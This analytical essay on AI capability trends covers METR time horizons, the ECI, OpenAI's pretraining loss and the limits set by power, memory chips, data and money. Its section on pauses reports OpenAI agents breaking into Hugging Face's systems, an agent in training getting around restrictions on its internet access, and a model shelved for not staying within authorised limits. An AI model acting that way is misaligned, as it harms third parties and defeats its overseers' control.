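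Mathematical problems checked in Lean are also an extreme case of tidy work, because they are stated precisely and Lean can check whether a proof is correct. Most office work has no such precise statement or clear check. Solving a problem also doesn't necessarily change anything outside mathematics. For example, the Aaronson–Ambainis result rules out a kind of quantum speed-up that most specialists already doubted, and it has no effect on how engineers build quantum computers.

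### Which trends to extend, and how far

The best-supported trend is growth in average ability on well-specified tasks that a machine can check, mainly in software and mathematics. METR's data and the ECI both show this growth, by different methods, and the proofs confirm that the ability extends beyond the tests. A forecaster can reasonably extend the trend for a year or two, using one version of the measure throughout and stating the result in index points or odds of success.

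A forecast in hours should stop near the longest tasks that people have been timed on. In the data Nguyen and Fithian analysed, the longest took about 30 hours, less than one doubling above the 16 hours METR measured in spring 2026. METR's newer tasks may justify going further. A forecast of month-long projects also needs an argument that difficulty keeps rising with length in the same way, and the existing chart can't show that it does.

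The trend on a single benchmark should be extended only up to the score where further gains start to depend on faulty questions. On SWE-bench Verified, that score could be as low as 84%. A plateau above that level would be weak evidence that models had stopped improving.

Work that calls for judgment, such as choosing what to research, hasn't yet been measured for long enough to project a trend. METR's November tests, on which models did worse at this kind of work, are closer to a starting point. Records of software releases and company profits are also short, and both have so far grown much more slowly than test scores. Since doubling the time horizon gives no reason to expect twice the output, anyone forecasting releases or profits should start with those records and then ask which bottlenecks better models might remove.

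## Whether progress has slowed or sped up since 2023

Anyone who extends the trend in AI progress by a year or two has to know how fast it is moving now, and people disagree about that. Since 2022, commentators have announced several times that progress was stalling, while others who looked at the same models thought it was speeding up.

### Announcements of a stall

Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. GPT-4 came out a year later and was far better than its predecessor. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), Marcus says the essay was about the limits of pure scaling, which is a narrower claim than the essay's title suggests. Even the narrower claim was premature, since GPT-4 owed much of its improvement to more pretraining.

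In November 2024 The Information, and then Bloomberg, reported that the largest new models were disappointing their developers. OpenAI's next model, called Orion internally, had reportedly improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and soon withdrew it, so the reports seem to have been accurate. But about six weeks after the reports, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that scored 76% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1. GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model from earlier in 2024, had scored about 5%.

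Claims that AI progress had slowed were most prominent after GPT-5 launched in August 2025. New Scientist wrote that the model's modest gains suggested a slowdown, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* cites both and argues that reporters were comparing GPT-5 with rival models a few months old, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. On one combination of leading benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69.

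The New Scientist article said that on many benchmarks, GPT-5 improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. When Obsolete asked which benchmarks, the reporter replied that models released years apart are hard to compare directly, but gave examples including MMLU, an exam-style test. GPT-3 had scored about 44% on MMLU and GPT-4 about 86%. GPT-5 could not have matched that gain of about 42 points, because the maximum score is 100%.

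Landymore recounts in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* that confidence returned in November 2025 with Google's Gemini 3. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on the ECI, four points above GPT-5, which had launched about three and a half months earlier. The gain that restored confidence was therefore about 14 points a year, in line with the existing trend. Landymore also quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, who saw a "clear possibility" that progress would hit a wall but considered that the less likely outcome.

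Talk of a plateau came back in January 2026, this time about GPT-5.2. Futurism's *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT Worse Than the Previous One* reports that OpenAI's chief executive admitted the company had "screwed up" the model's writing, explaining that it had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. Claude Opus 4.6, which has an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, came out the following month.

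These episodes show that a single launch is weak evidence of whether progress has slowed or sped up. At 14 points a year, a model that arrives three months after the previous leader should gain about 3.5 points. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro alone ran from 151.5 to 158.4, so an ordinary launch can look like a stall or a leap. The episodes don't prove that every future claim of a stall will be wrong, and anyone listing them tends to pick the claims that failed.

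### Testing eight curves on data they had not seen

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace more systematically in April 2026. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indexes it built itself, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. It then fitted eight curves to each measure. Here $y$ is the score, $t$ is time in years, and the other letters are fitted constants.

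| Curve | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a + bt$ | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump, a new pace, or both |
| Line with an optional break | Straight, with at most one bend | A new pace from some date |
| Log-augmented | $a + t(b + c \ln t)$ | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | A pace that rises by the same amount each year |
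| Power law | $a + b(t + t_0)^p$ | Acceleration set by the exponent $p$, which is above 1 |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | A pace that rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | An infinite score on a finite date |

A close fit to past data would not have shown which curve was right. In the forum discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, one commenter pointed out that a bent line always fits better than a straight one, because the analyst can adjust an extra parameter to match the last data point.

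Epoch AI's test avoids this problem by judging each curve on results left out of the fit. For the ECI, it first fitted all eight curves to the models released up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve's predictions were from the scores of later models. It then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process until the data ran out. Epoch AI decided in advance that its main measure would be the errors within six months of the last fitted model. A shorter period would hardly count as forecasting, and a longer one would leave too few results to check.

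The single line did worse than the alternatives on three of the four measures. Across those three, the best results came from fitting reasoning models separately from other models. In that fit, reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. On any one measure, though, some of the steadily accelerating curves did about as well. Epoch AI therefore has good evidence that progress sped up but can't say exactly how the pace has changed since. The result held when Epoch AI adjusted the data so that more frequent launches wouldn't look like faster progress.

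The test has some limits as evidence about the future. Epoch AI included the reasoning split because it already knew that reasoning models had arrived, and a forecaster in early 2024 could not have chosen that curve. Five of the other curves can only accelerate, and the list contains no sigmoid, so the test was much better suited to finding a speed-up than a slowdown. The three measures that agree also cover many of the same models and skills, so they are not fully independent evidence.

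WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused on those conditions in reinforcement learning. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

If developers' choice of training explains the exception, the speed-up may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning best. Altman's remarks about GPT-5.2 fit this explanation, since OpenAI improved the skills it was working on and let the writing get worse. Someone who used AI mainly to draft prose could have correctly seen a plateau while programmers saw rapid gains.

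### How the starting date changes the pace

Even within METR's own figures, the answer depends heavily on which years an analyst includes. In January 2026 METR published doubling times for three periods. The last column extends each rate for a year from the 16-hour horizon of spring 2026.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 58 hours |
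| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 110 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 275 hours |

At the slowest rate, models would reach tasks of about a week and a half of full-time work, and at the fastest, nearly seven weeks. METR later lowered its time-horizon estimates for some recent models by up to 20%, but that is about a third of a doubling and would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by only a few days.

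Shorter periods reflect current methods better, but they contain fewer models, and recent models are the hardest to measure. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 began at 5 hours, below the estimate for GPT-5.2. Lee concluded in April 2026 that the acceleration of the previous few months might be a statistical artefact, and quoted METR's David Rein, who called the measurement "extremely noisy".

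Epoch AI found that the best score on the ECI, a steadier measure, grew 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% from October 2024. METR's own doubling times suggest a larger change, since 89 days is less than half of 196, and the 196-day figure already includes the fast years. With so few models, the estimated speed-up depends heavily on how an analyst divides the record into periods.

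The dates do not quite fit the view that reasoning models caused all of this, because OpenAI released the first one in September 2024, five months after the ECI's apparent change of pace. Developers may already have been using reinforcement learning to make models better at programming. One commenter in the METR trend discussion mentions Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June 2024 and was so good at software engineering that people suspected this at the time. Epoch AI also notes that several changes, including more reinforcement learning and more computation when answering, arrived within a few months of each other, so its label "reasoning" covers all of them.

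Since that change, the ECI has risen at a fairly constant 14 to 16 points a year. Each doubling of the 80% time horizon corresponds to about five points, so 15 points a year means about three doublings, or one every four months. This is between METR's doubling times of 89 and 196 days.

Whether these numbers show a further speed-up depends on which models are compared. The score rose by about 11 points a year from o1 to GPT-5, and by about 15 from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. But o1 and GPT-5 are only eight months apart, so if each score is uncertain by 3 or 4 points, the rate between them is uncertain by about 7 points a year. Marcus noted in May 2026 that even Claude Mythos Preview, whose time horizon had alarmed many people, was not far off the ECI's trend.

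Progress on these measures is faster than in 2023, but the public ECI shows little sign that it has kept accelerating since late 2024. METR's review of Anthropic, which included unreleased models, suggests that progress since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as before, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

All these measures combine the effects of pretraining with those of everything developers do afterwards. In November 2026 OpenAI published a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, with figures that separate the two. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the log-perplexity, or average loss per token, of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured after pretraining and before any later training. The test text was a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. An average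 loss of $L$ is easier to picture as $e^{-L}$, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| OpenAI's model for open mathematics problems, 2026 | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

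The 2026 model is the one Pachocki says began producing groundbreaking mathematics. The forum user gw (2026) guesses in *gw's Shortform*, based on the labels on OpenAI's chart, that it was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining.

The increase from 40% to 47% applies to every token, so it compounds. For a typical stretch of code 100 tokens long, the newer model would give the correct text a probability about three million times as high as GPT-4 would.

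The loss fell unevenly. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then began to improve with GPT-5.3. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), fitted two joined lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the slower rate, four years of work would have lowered the loss only slightly more than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 did.

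People who said in 2024 and 2025 that pretraining had stopped producing gains were therefore nearly right about OpenAI, but wrong about what would follow. While OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed, the ECI of its models rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5, largely through reasoning and other training done after pretraining. A sceptic who had seen the company's private chart in the summer of 2025 would have had better evidence for a stall than any journalist, but would still have forecast later progress poorly.

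The sceptic would also have been wrong to treat the flat line as a permanent limit on pretraining, because the loss started falling again within months. This fairly directly supports the argument that a list of known obstacles makes a poor forecast, but it is weaker evidence for extending the new, steeper line, which covers less than ten months.

The loss doesn't capture all the progress made during the flat period. GPT-4.5, which was much larger than other models released around the same time, scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did in 2026, so extra scale did lower the loss when OpenAI paid for it. Obsolete lists a price of $37.50 per million tokens for GPT-4 and $3.44 for GPT-5. Prices don't reveal a model's size, but the drop suggests that OpenAI used part of its improvement in methods to make models cheaper to run instead of better at prediction.

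### Doubts about the loss curve

The most specific worry concerns the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Zvi mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer needed 3% fewer tokens for the same code, each token would cover about 3% more text, and an equally good model would show a loss of 0.94 instead of 0.91. That would hide more than a year of progress at the slower rate. The tokenizer change could explain part of the flat stretch, but the steep fall came almost two years later. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests reporting the loss per byte of text so that companies with different tokenizers can compare their models.

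Zvi reports Toby Ord's broader concern that the shape of the whole curve is a measurement artefact. Zvi doubts this but accepts that it's possible, and adds that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. The sample is also unusual because it consists of one company's code. Newer models may have trained on more code in a similar style, which would lower their loss on this sample without improving their predictions of other text as much.

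Zvi reports that Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, tested its own MAI-2 Base on the same sample with the same tokenizer and got a log-perplexity of 0.819. This is close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, so low scores are not unique to OpenAI's models. But one result from a close business partner can't confirm the bend in 2026, because Microsoft gave no earlier scores to compare it with.

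OpenAI doesn't know how low the loss on this code can go, so the table shows what the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would mean for several possible floors. The last column uses the exponents from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, which may not hold for this code, and assumes no change in methods.

| Floor | Fall in reducible loss | Equivalent growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 5 to 6 times |
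| 0.5 | 37% | 13 to 19 times |
| 0.6 | 48% | 41 to 71 times |

So the same published numbers could be consistent with a moderate advance or an enormous one. But a floor can't explain the steepening in 2026, because the loss should fall more slowly as a model approaches the floor.

How closely loss tracks ability is a separate question. Pachocki argues that GPT-4's loss was low enough for productive step-by-step reasoning and that losses below 0.8 brought major advances in mathematics and cybersecurity, though he concedes that nobody could have known this in advance. Zvi objects that almost everything about AI models improved over the same years, so the correlation doesn't show that lower loss caused the advances in mathematics. Training a model to reason greatly improves its abilities without lowering this loss. PYMNTS cites Google DeepMind researchers who warn that a low score doesn't prove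 a model's answers are accurate.

### A new pace or a one-time catch-up

The user gw offers an explanation of the bend that gives much less reason to expect similar gains to follow. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips kept growing. Once it solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of research and much more compute almost at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model it was finishing then as the result of two years of research. gw doesn't claim this is definitely true, but says METR's analysis should have included it as the default explanation.

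OpenAI's account is fairly similar. Pachocki attributes most of the steep fall to long-term investments in research and compute and a smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

The public ECI gives some further reason for caution. If pretraining began improving seven times as fast in February 2026 and nothing else had changed, overall capability should have started rising faster, yet the index kept rising at about its earlier pace. The pretraining gains may not have reached released models yet, or gains from reinforcement learning may have shrunk as gains from pretraining returned, roughly as Ord predicted.

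The next few models should help show whether the change is lasting or a catch-up. At the pace since February 2026, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 in about five or six months. At the average pace since GPT-3.5, roughly 0.05 a year, it would take 14 to 19 months. OpenAI's chart already includes an unreleased model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the fall had not ended by November.

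## What could stop compute, data and money from growing

Pretraining gains like OpenAI's depend partly on adding compute, which requires enough electricity, chips, data and money. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the physical inputs would probably allow a training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP by 2030. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, roughly the same ratio as between GPT-4 and GPT-2.

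### Epoch's four ceilings

Epoch based its estimate of power needs on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Counting cooling and supporting equipment, each chip needs about 1,700 watts, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Power would then have to grow only about 200-fold, to around 6 gigawatts (GW).

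Epoch then estimated the power supply. US data centres had about 40 GW of capacity, which would reach 90 GW by 2030 if it grew 15% a year. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of that and use 80% of its share, or 8 GW, for one training run. It would have to spread the run over several sites, because Epoch doubted that a single campus would exceed 5 GW.

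The supply of AI chips was limited by packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and by production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory these chips need. Manufacturers' plans suggested that output of AI chips would grow by 30% to 100% a year. At those rates, a leading developer could have the equivalent of 20 million to 400 million H100s for one training run.

The fourth ceiling, after power, chips and data, is latency. A model trains on one batch of tokens at a time, and each batch has to pass through the model's layers in order. Adding chips lets a developer use bigger batches, but beyond some size a bigger batch hardly helps. The shortest possible run is therefore

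$$\text{time} = \frac{D}{B} \times n \times \tau$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens, $B$ is the number in each batch, $n$ is the number of layers and $\tau$ is the minimum time per layer. Take $B$ as 60 million and $\tau$ as 120 millionths of a second, two of Epoch's figures. A model with 1,000 layers needs at least 0.12 seconds per batch, so nine months is long enough for about 200 million batches, or 12 quadrillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is a run of about $4 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP.

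| Limit | Largest run it would allow by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power | $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Chips | $1 \times 10^{29}$ to $5 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Data | $6 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ |
| Latency | $3 \times 10^{30}$ to $1 \times 10^{32}$ |

Epoch expected power to run short first, followed by chips. Its range for the training compute that power would allow spans a factor of 100, but implies a much narrower range of growth rates. Starting from Grok 4's estimated $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in mid-2025, training compute would have to grow 2.1-fold a year to reach the bottom of the range by mid-2030, and 5.2-fold a year to reach the top. Reaching Epoch's central estimate of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would take 3.3-fold growth a year, which is some slowing from the fivefold annual growth since 2020.

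At the lowest of these rates, the figures from Ho and colleagues imply that another step like the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take about two and a half years, compared with a little under two now. It would take about four years if gains from better methods shrank in proportion. A power shortage on this scale would slow AI progress a good deal but would not end it.

### Power and construction since 2024

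Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* raised the estimated power needed for the largest training runs in 2030 to about 10 GW. Epoch still considered continued growth feasible, because developers were already spreading runs across sites and could add solar panels with batteries, or gas generators that don't need a grid connection.

Builders have since fallen behind their plans. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30% to 50% of that year's data-centre projects would be late, compared with 26% in 2025. Sims's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* reports that at least 16 GW of US projects were due by the end of 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction. More than 25 GW was planned for 2027, with less than 10 GW under construction. By October 2026, at least 47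 large US projects had been delayed, withdrawn or refused that year, according to a Financial Times count cited in 정's *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (2026).

These figures show that announced plans are a poor guide to what companies will build, but they don't show that Epoch's ceiling was too high. In its central case, US capacity for AI grows from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 30 GW by 2030. At a steady growth rate, that requires adding about 3 GW in 2026 and 4.5 GW in 2027, which is less than builders already had under construction for those years. But it also requires adding almost 10 GW in 2029, and Business Report's *Is America’s data center boom slowing down?* gives some reason to doubt that builders will add that much. Total US data-centre capacity under construction fell from 6.35 GW at the end of 2024 to 5.99 GW a year later, its first fall since 2020. Only 1.4% of space in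 the main markets was vacant, so a lack of demand didn't cause the fall.

Delays also slow growth less than they seem to. If every data centre opened a year late, computing capacity would follow the same curve one year later. Growth would stay slower only if the delays kept getting longer. As of June 2026, delays hadn't stopped the largest sites from growing. The computing capacity of the largest data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

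### Memory chips

Memory is the tightest part of the chip supply. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) competes for factory capacity with ordinary memory (DRAM), and three companies make about 90% of the world's DRAM. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* reports that HBM's share of DRAM production could rise from 20% in 2026 to nearly 30% in 2027, which would increase HBM supply by nearly half without new factories.

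Manufacturers can't keep moving memory from consumer devices to AI data centres for long. The data centres already take roughly 70% of the world's DRAM, so giving them all the memory that now goes into phones, laptops and games consoles would add only 43%. The computing power of new AI chips has recently grown 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate the extra memory would support about five months of growth. After that, chipmakers would need new factories or designs that do more with the same memory.

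The new factories will take a while. VGC's *Memory maker warns shortages will get worse in 2027* quotes the chief executive of Micron, one of the three, who expects supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 and can't say when supply will catch up with demand. Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, reports that the head of the memory firm Team Group thinks supply is unlikely to match demand before late 2028. Memory makers benefit when fear of a shortage makes customers order early, so their forecasts deserve some suspicion. Micron's statement that it has already sold most of its 2027 output is better evidence of a shortage.

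Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, describes investors who worry about a glut of memory chips, and Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, also lists overcapacity as a risk. A glut wouldn't necessarily help AI grow faster, because it could come from AI companies cutting their orders just as the new factories open.

Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply for a few more years because each one uses only a small share of it. *AI in 2030* puts a frontier run's share of installed AI capacity at about 2.5%, while Epoch's 2024 analysis suggested that one run could use up to about 26%. If training compute grows fivefold a year and installed capacity 2.5-fold, the share doubles every year and reaches 26% around the end of 2028. After that, training runs could grow only as fast as installed AI capacity. The date is approximate, but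 researchers can measure both growth rates.

### When the text runs out

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, which used work by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, gives a central estimate of about 500 trillion tokens of text on the public web, not counting duplicates. The amount of text available for training could be as low as 100 trillion tokens, counting only collections already compiled, or as high as 3,000 trillion with private text. The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens.

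If the stock is $S$, current use is $D_0$ and use grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the text lasts

$$\frac{\ln(S/D_0)}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

Training sets have grown 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, 500 trillion tokens would last three and a half years, until about the start of 2028. With the low estimate of the number of tokens, they would run out in mid-2026, and with the high estimate, in late 2029. Epoch's 2024 analysis gave a central date of about 2029 because it assumed that developers would follow the Chinchilla balance, under which data only doubles each year when compute grows fourfold. Developers have increased their use of data faster than this by training smaller models for longer.

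The earliest of these dates has passed, and OpenAI's pretraining improved faster in 2026 than before. So either the low estimate was wrong or developers have found other data.

One option is to train on the same text several times. Epoch's most generous estimate of the data available by 2030, about 20 quadrillion tokens, assumes ten passes over everything. Compute rises with the square of the data under the Chinchilla balance, so without repetition the top of the data range would drop about 100-fold, from $2 \times 10^{32}$ to around $2 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP. The higher figure treats the tenth pass as equal to the first, which is surely too optimistic, so the true figure should lie between the two.

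Images and video are another source of training data. The internet holds about 10 trillion images and a similar number of seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, they would add roughly 400 trillion tokens, nearly as much as the text. But Epoch considered anything from 2 to 290 tokens per image plausible, and nobody knows how much a model learns about subjects such as mathematics or law from unrelated video.

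Developers can also have models write training data. In Epoch's rough calculation, generating enough good synthetic text takes about as much compute as training on it, so the total compute needed roughly doubles. If a developer's compute grows fivefold a year, the doubling delays them by about five months. The method works best where a program can check answers and discard the wrong ones. Without such a check, errors can build up as models train on the output of other models.

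Reinforcement learning has done the most to reduce the need for human-written text. *AI in 2030* estimates that people supplied only tens of millions of tokens of checkable problems for the reasoning training of DeepSeek's R1, and that the model generated trillions of tokens of attempts from them. On this evidence, a shortage of text is unlikely to stop progress in programming and mathematics before 2030. It could still slow progress in fields where answers are hard to check, or where new data must come from a laboratory.

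### How long the money can last

Developers have paid for a growing share of their rising compute costs out of revenue. Karpf (2026) mentions in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic had two profitable quarters in a row.

Companies will find it harder to keep expanding compute if its cost grows faster than their revenue. Anthropic's compute bill has grown fourfold a year, while Epoch found that AI companies' revenue was growing threefold a year in 2025. At those rates, a compute bill that starts at half of a company's revenue would exceed all of it in about 2.4 years. Investors would then have to pay the difference.

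AI developers rent much of their compute from younger companies that borrow to build data centres. 정 reports that shares in one of these, CoreWeave, fell 23.6% in a week in October 2026, and that some of the sector's bonds were trading at distressed prices. Two related firms postponed or shelved plans to list their shares. Anthropic could reportedly cancel a $45 billion contract with the British firm Nscale if Nscale fails to finance or deliver a site in West Virginia. A developer with healthy sales can therefore still lose capacity because the company it rents from can't borrow. Stronger companies could take over some of the unfinished sites, but the capacity would probably arrive later than planned.

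Even willing investors can't keep multiplying their spending for long. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. If spending starts at $S_0$ and grows by a factor of $g$ each year, it reaches a share $s$ of world output $W$ after

$$n = \frac{\ln(sW/S_0)}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

The table ignores growth in world output, which would add less than a year to any of the figures.

| Annual spending now | Growth each year | Years to 2% | Years to 5% | Years to 10% |
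|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI capital spending, $1 trillion | 1.5-fold | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| All AI capital spending, $1 trillion | 1.77-fold, as the four largest spenders planned for 2026 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Anthropic's compute, $40 billion | 4-fold | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 |

The growth in the last row can't continue much past 2030 under any assumptions, because Anthropic alone would then be spending a tenth of the world's economic output. Even if the starting figure were half as large, growth would reach that point only six months later.

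Spending 5% of world output would mean $6 trillion a year, a tenth of what Epoch says the world pays for labour. Investors might agree to that if AI could do a large part of office work, but would be foolish to otherwise. The financial limit therefore depends partly on how capable AI becomes. Its timing is the hardest to predict, because lenders can change their minds within a week, while a power shortage takes years to develop. If spending stopped growing, the compute it buys would still grow about 1.5-fold a year as chips improved.

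### Things that take time

A developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date has to decide when to start training. An early start allows a longer run, but on older chips and with older methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate $r$, a run of $L$ years is worth an amount proportional to

$$L\,e^{-rL}$$

which is largest when $L = 1/r$. With chips improving 1.5-fold a year per dollar and methods threefold, the best length is about eight months. If the developer's budget also grows 3.5-fold a year, waiting becomes more attractive and the best length falls to a little over four months.

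Longer runs therefore can't add much more growth. *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier runs had settled at around two months, although Epoch's data over a longer period show them lengthening. The power estimate assumed that runs would triple in length. If they instead stay close to the 72 days that Llama 3.1 405B took, a run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would need about 17 GW rather than 6, and the 8 GW in Epoch's central estimate of supply would support a run only about half that size.

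Some research steps also have to happen in order. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but five successive design decisions that each require the result of a new two-month run take ten months, however many chips the company has.

Power takes even longer. Companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but new US power sources have recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and transmission lines take about ten. Epoch thought that a company planning three to five years ahead could get far more electricity than Epoch's estimates allowed. To have that electricity in 2030, a company would need to start planning by 2027.

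### Pauses and proposed ceilings

People can also slow AI on purpose. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The Press Trust of India reported a broader pause in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

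None of this was related to scaling laws, and it had little effect on the trend. By early December, the blog thezvi was describing the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the latest frontier model. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. At 14 ECI points a year, a six-week delay sets progress back by about 1.6 points, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. A company can also make up some of the lost time because its researchers keep working and new chips keep arriving during a pause.

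Rules that apply to every new model would do more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes one of them, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successors. If each model takes six months to build and helps build the next, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to nine months and cut the pace by a third. The 14-day wait that Anthropic plans to try would cut it by about 7%. The actual slowdown would be smaller in both cases, because developers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

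Another proposal would let the government block training when a model's capabilities pass certain thresholds without matching progress in safety. The block could last weeks or years, depending on the safety research. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and permanently outlaw AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

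Binding limits on AI development don't look likely soon. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met little enthusiasm outside Anthropic, and President Trump has warned that strict rules could slow the United States down. A serious accident could change that quickly, and the past trend in capability doesn't help us judge how likely such an accident is. Deliberate limits would also make a slowdown harder to interpret. If the ECI rose by only eight points in 2027, observers would need to know whether developers had struggled to improve their models or had held them back.

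### Limits that leave no trace in past data

Researchers can estimate the limits on power, text and money because they know what to measure. There may be other limits that nobody is measuring, and METR's reviewers at Anthropic weren't confident that they had ruled these out.

A limit of this kind doesn't affect a trend until it is reached. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that progress $P$ needs both compute $K$ and problems that a machine can check $Q$, and that whichever is scarcer sets the result:

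$$P = \min(K, Q)$$

Suppose there are enough problems at first for 100 times the current compute, and that compute then grows fivefold a year while the supply of problems grows 1.5-fold. Progress is exactly fivefold a year for 3.8 years and 1.5-fold a year afterwards. A forecaster with three years of perfect measurements would find no sign of the coming change, because growth slows abruptly, whereas a sigmoid starts to bend before it flattens.

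Past growth in AI relied on several surpluses of this sort. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* points out that before ChatGPT, vast amounts of text were already digital and most office work had moved to computers. Neither held AI back, so its growth rate didn't show how much it depended on them, and people could easily overlook this. The post expects some of these advantages to run out.

The main reply is that AI researchers have run short of data before and found a way around the shortage each time. Early language models learned from small datasets, each made for a single purpose such as answering questions, until OpenAI's first GPT model showed that general text would work. Programs that learned Go from human games were limited to the games people had played, but AlphaZero trained entirely on games against itself. When human-written problems with checkable answers were scarce, reasoning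 models produced their own training material by attempting each problem many times.

This record is a reason for optimism, since anyone who had predicted that each shortage would halt progress would have been wrong three times. But people remember these cases because the solutions worked. In robotics and much of biology, data are still scarce and progress has been slower. The solutions also depended on something that already existed, such as the text on the web or a game with fixed rules, and the next shortage may have no such substitute. Two of the three solutions replaced human data with compute, which doesn't help if compute runs short.

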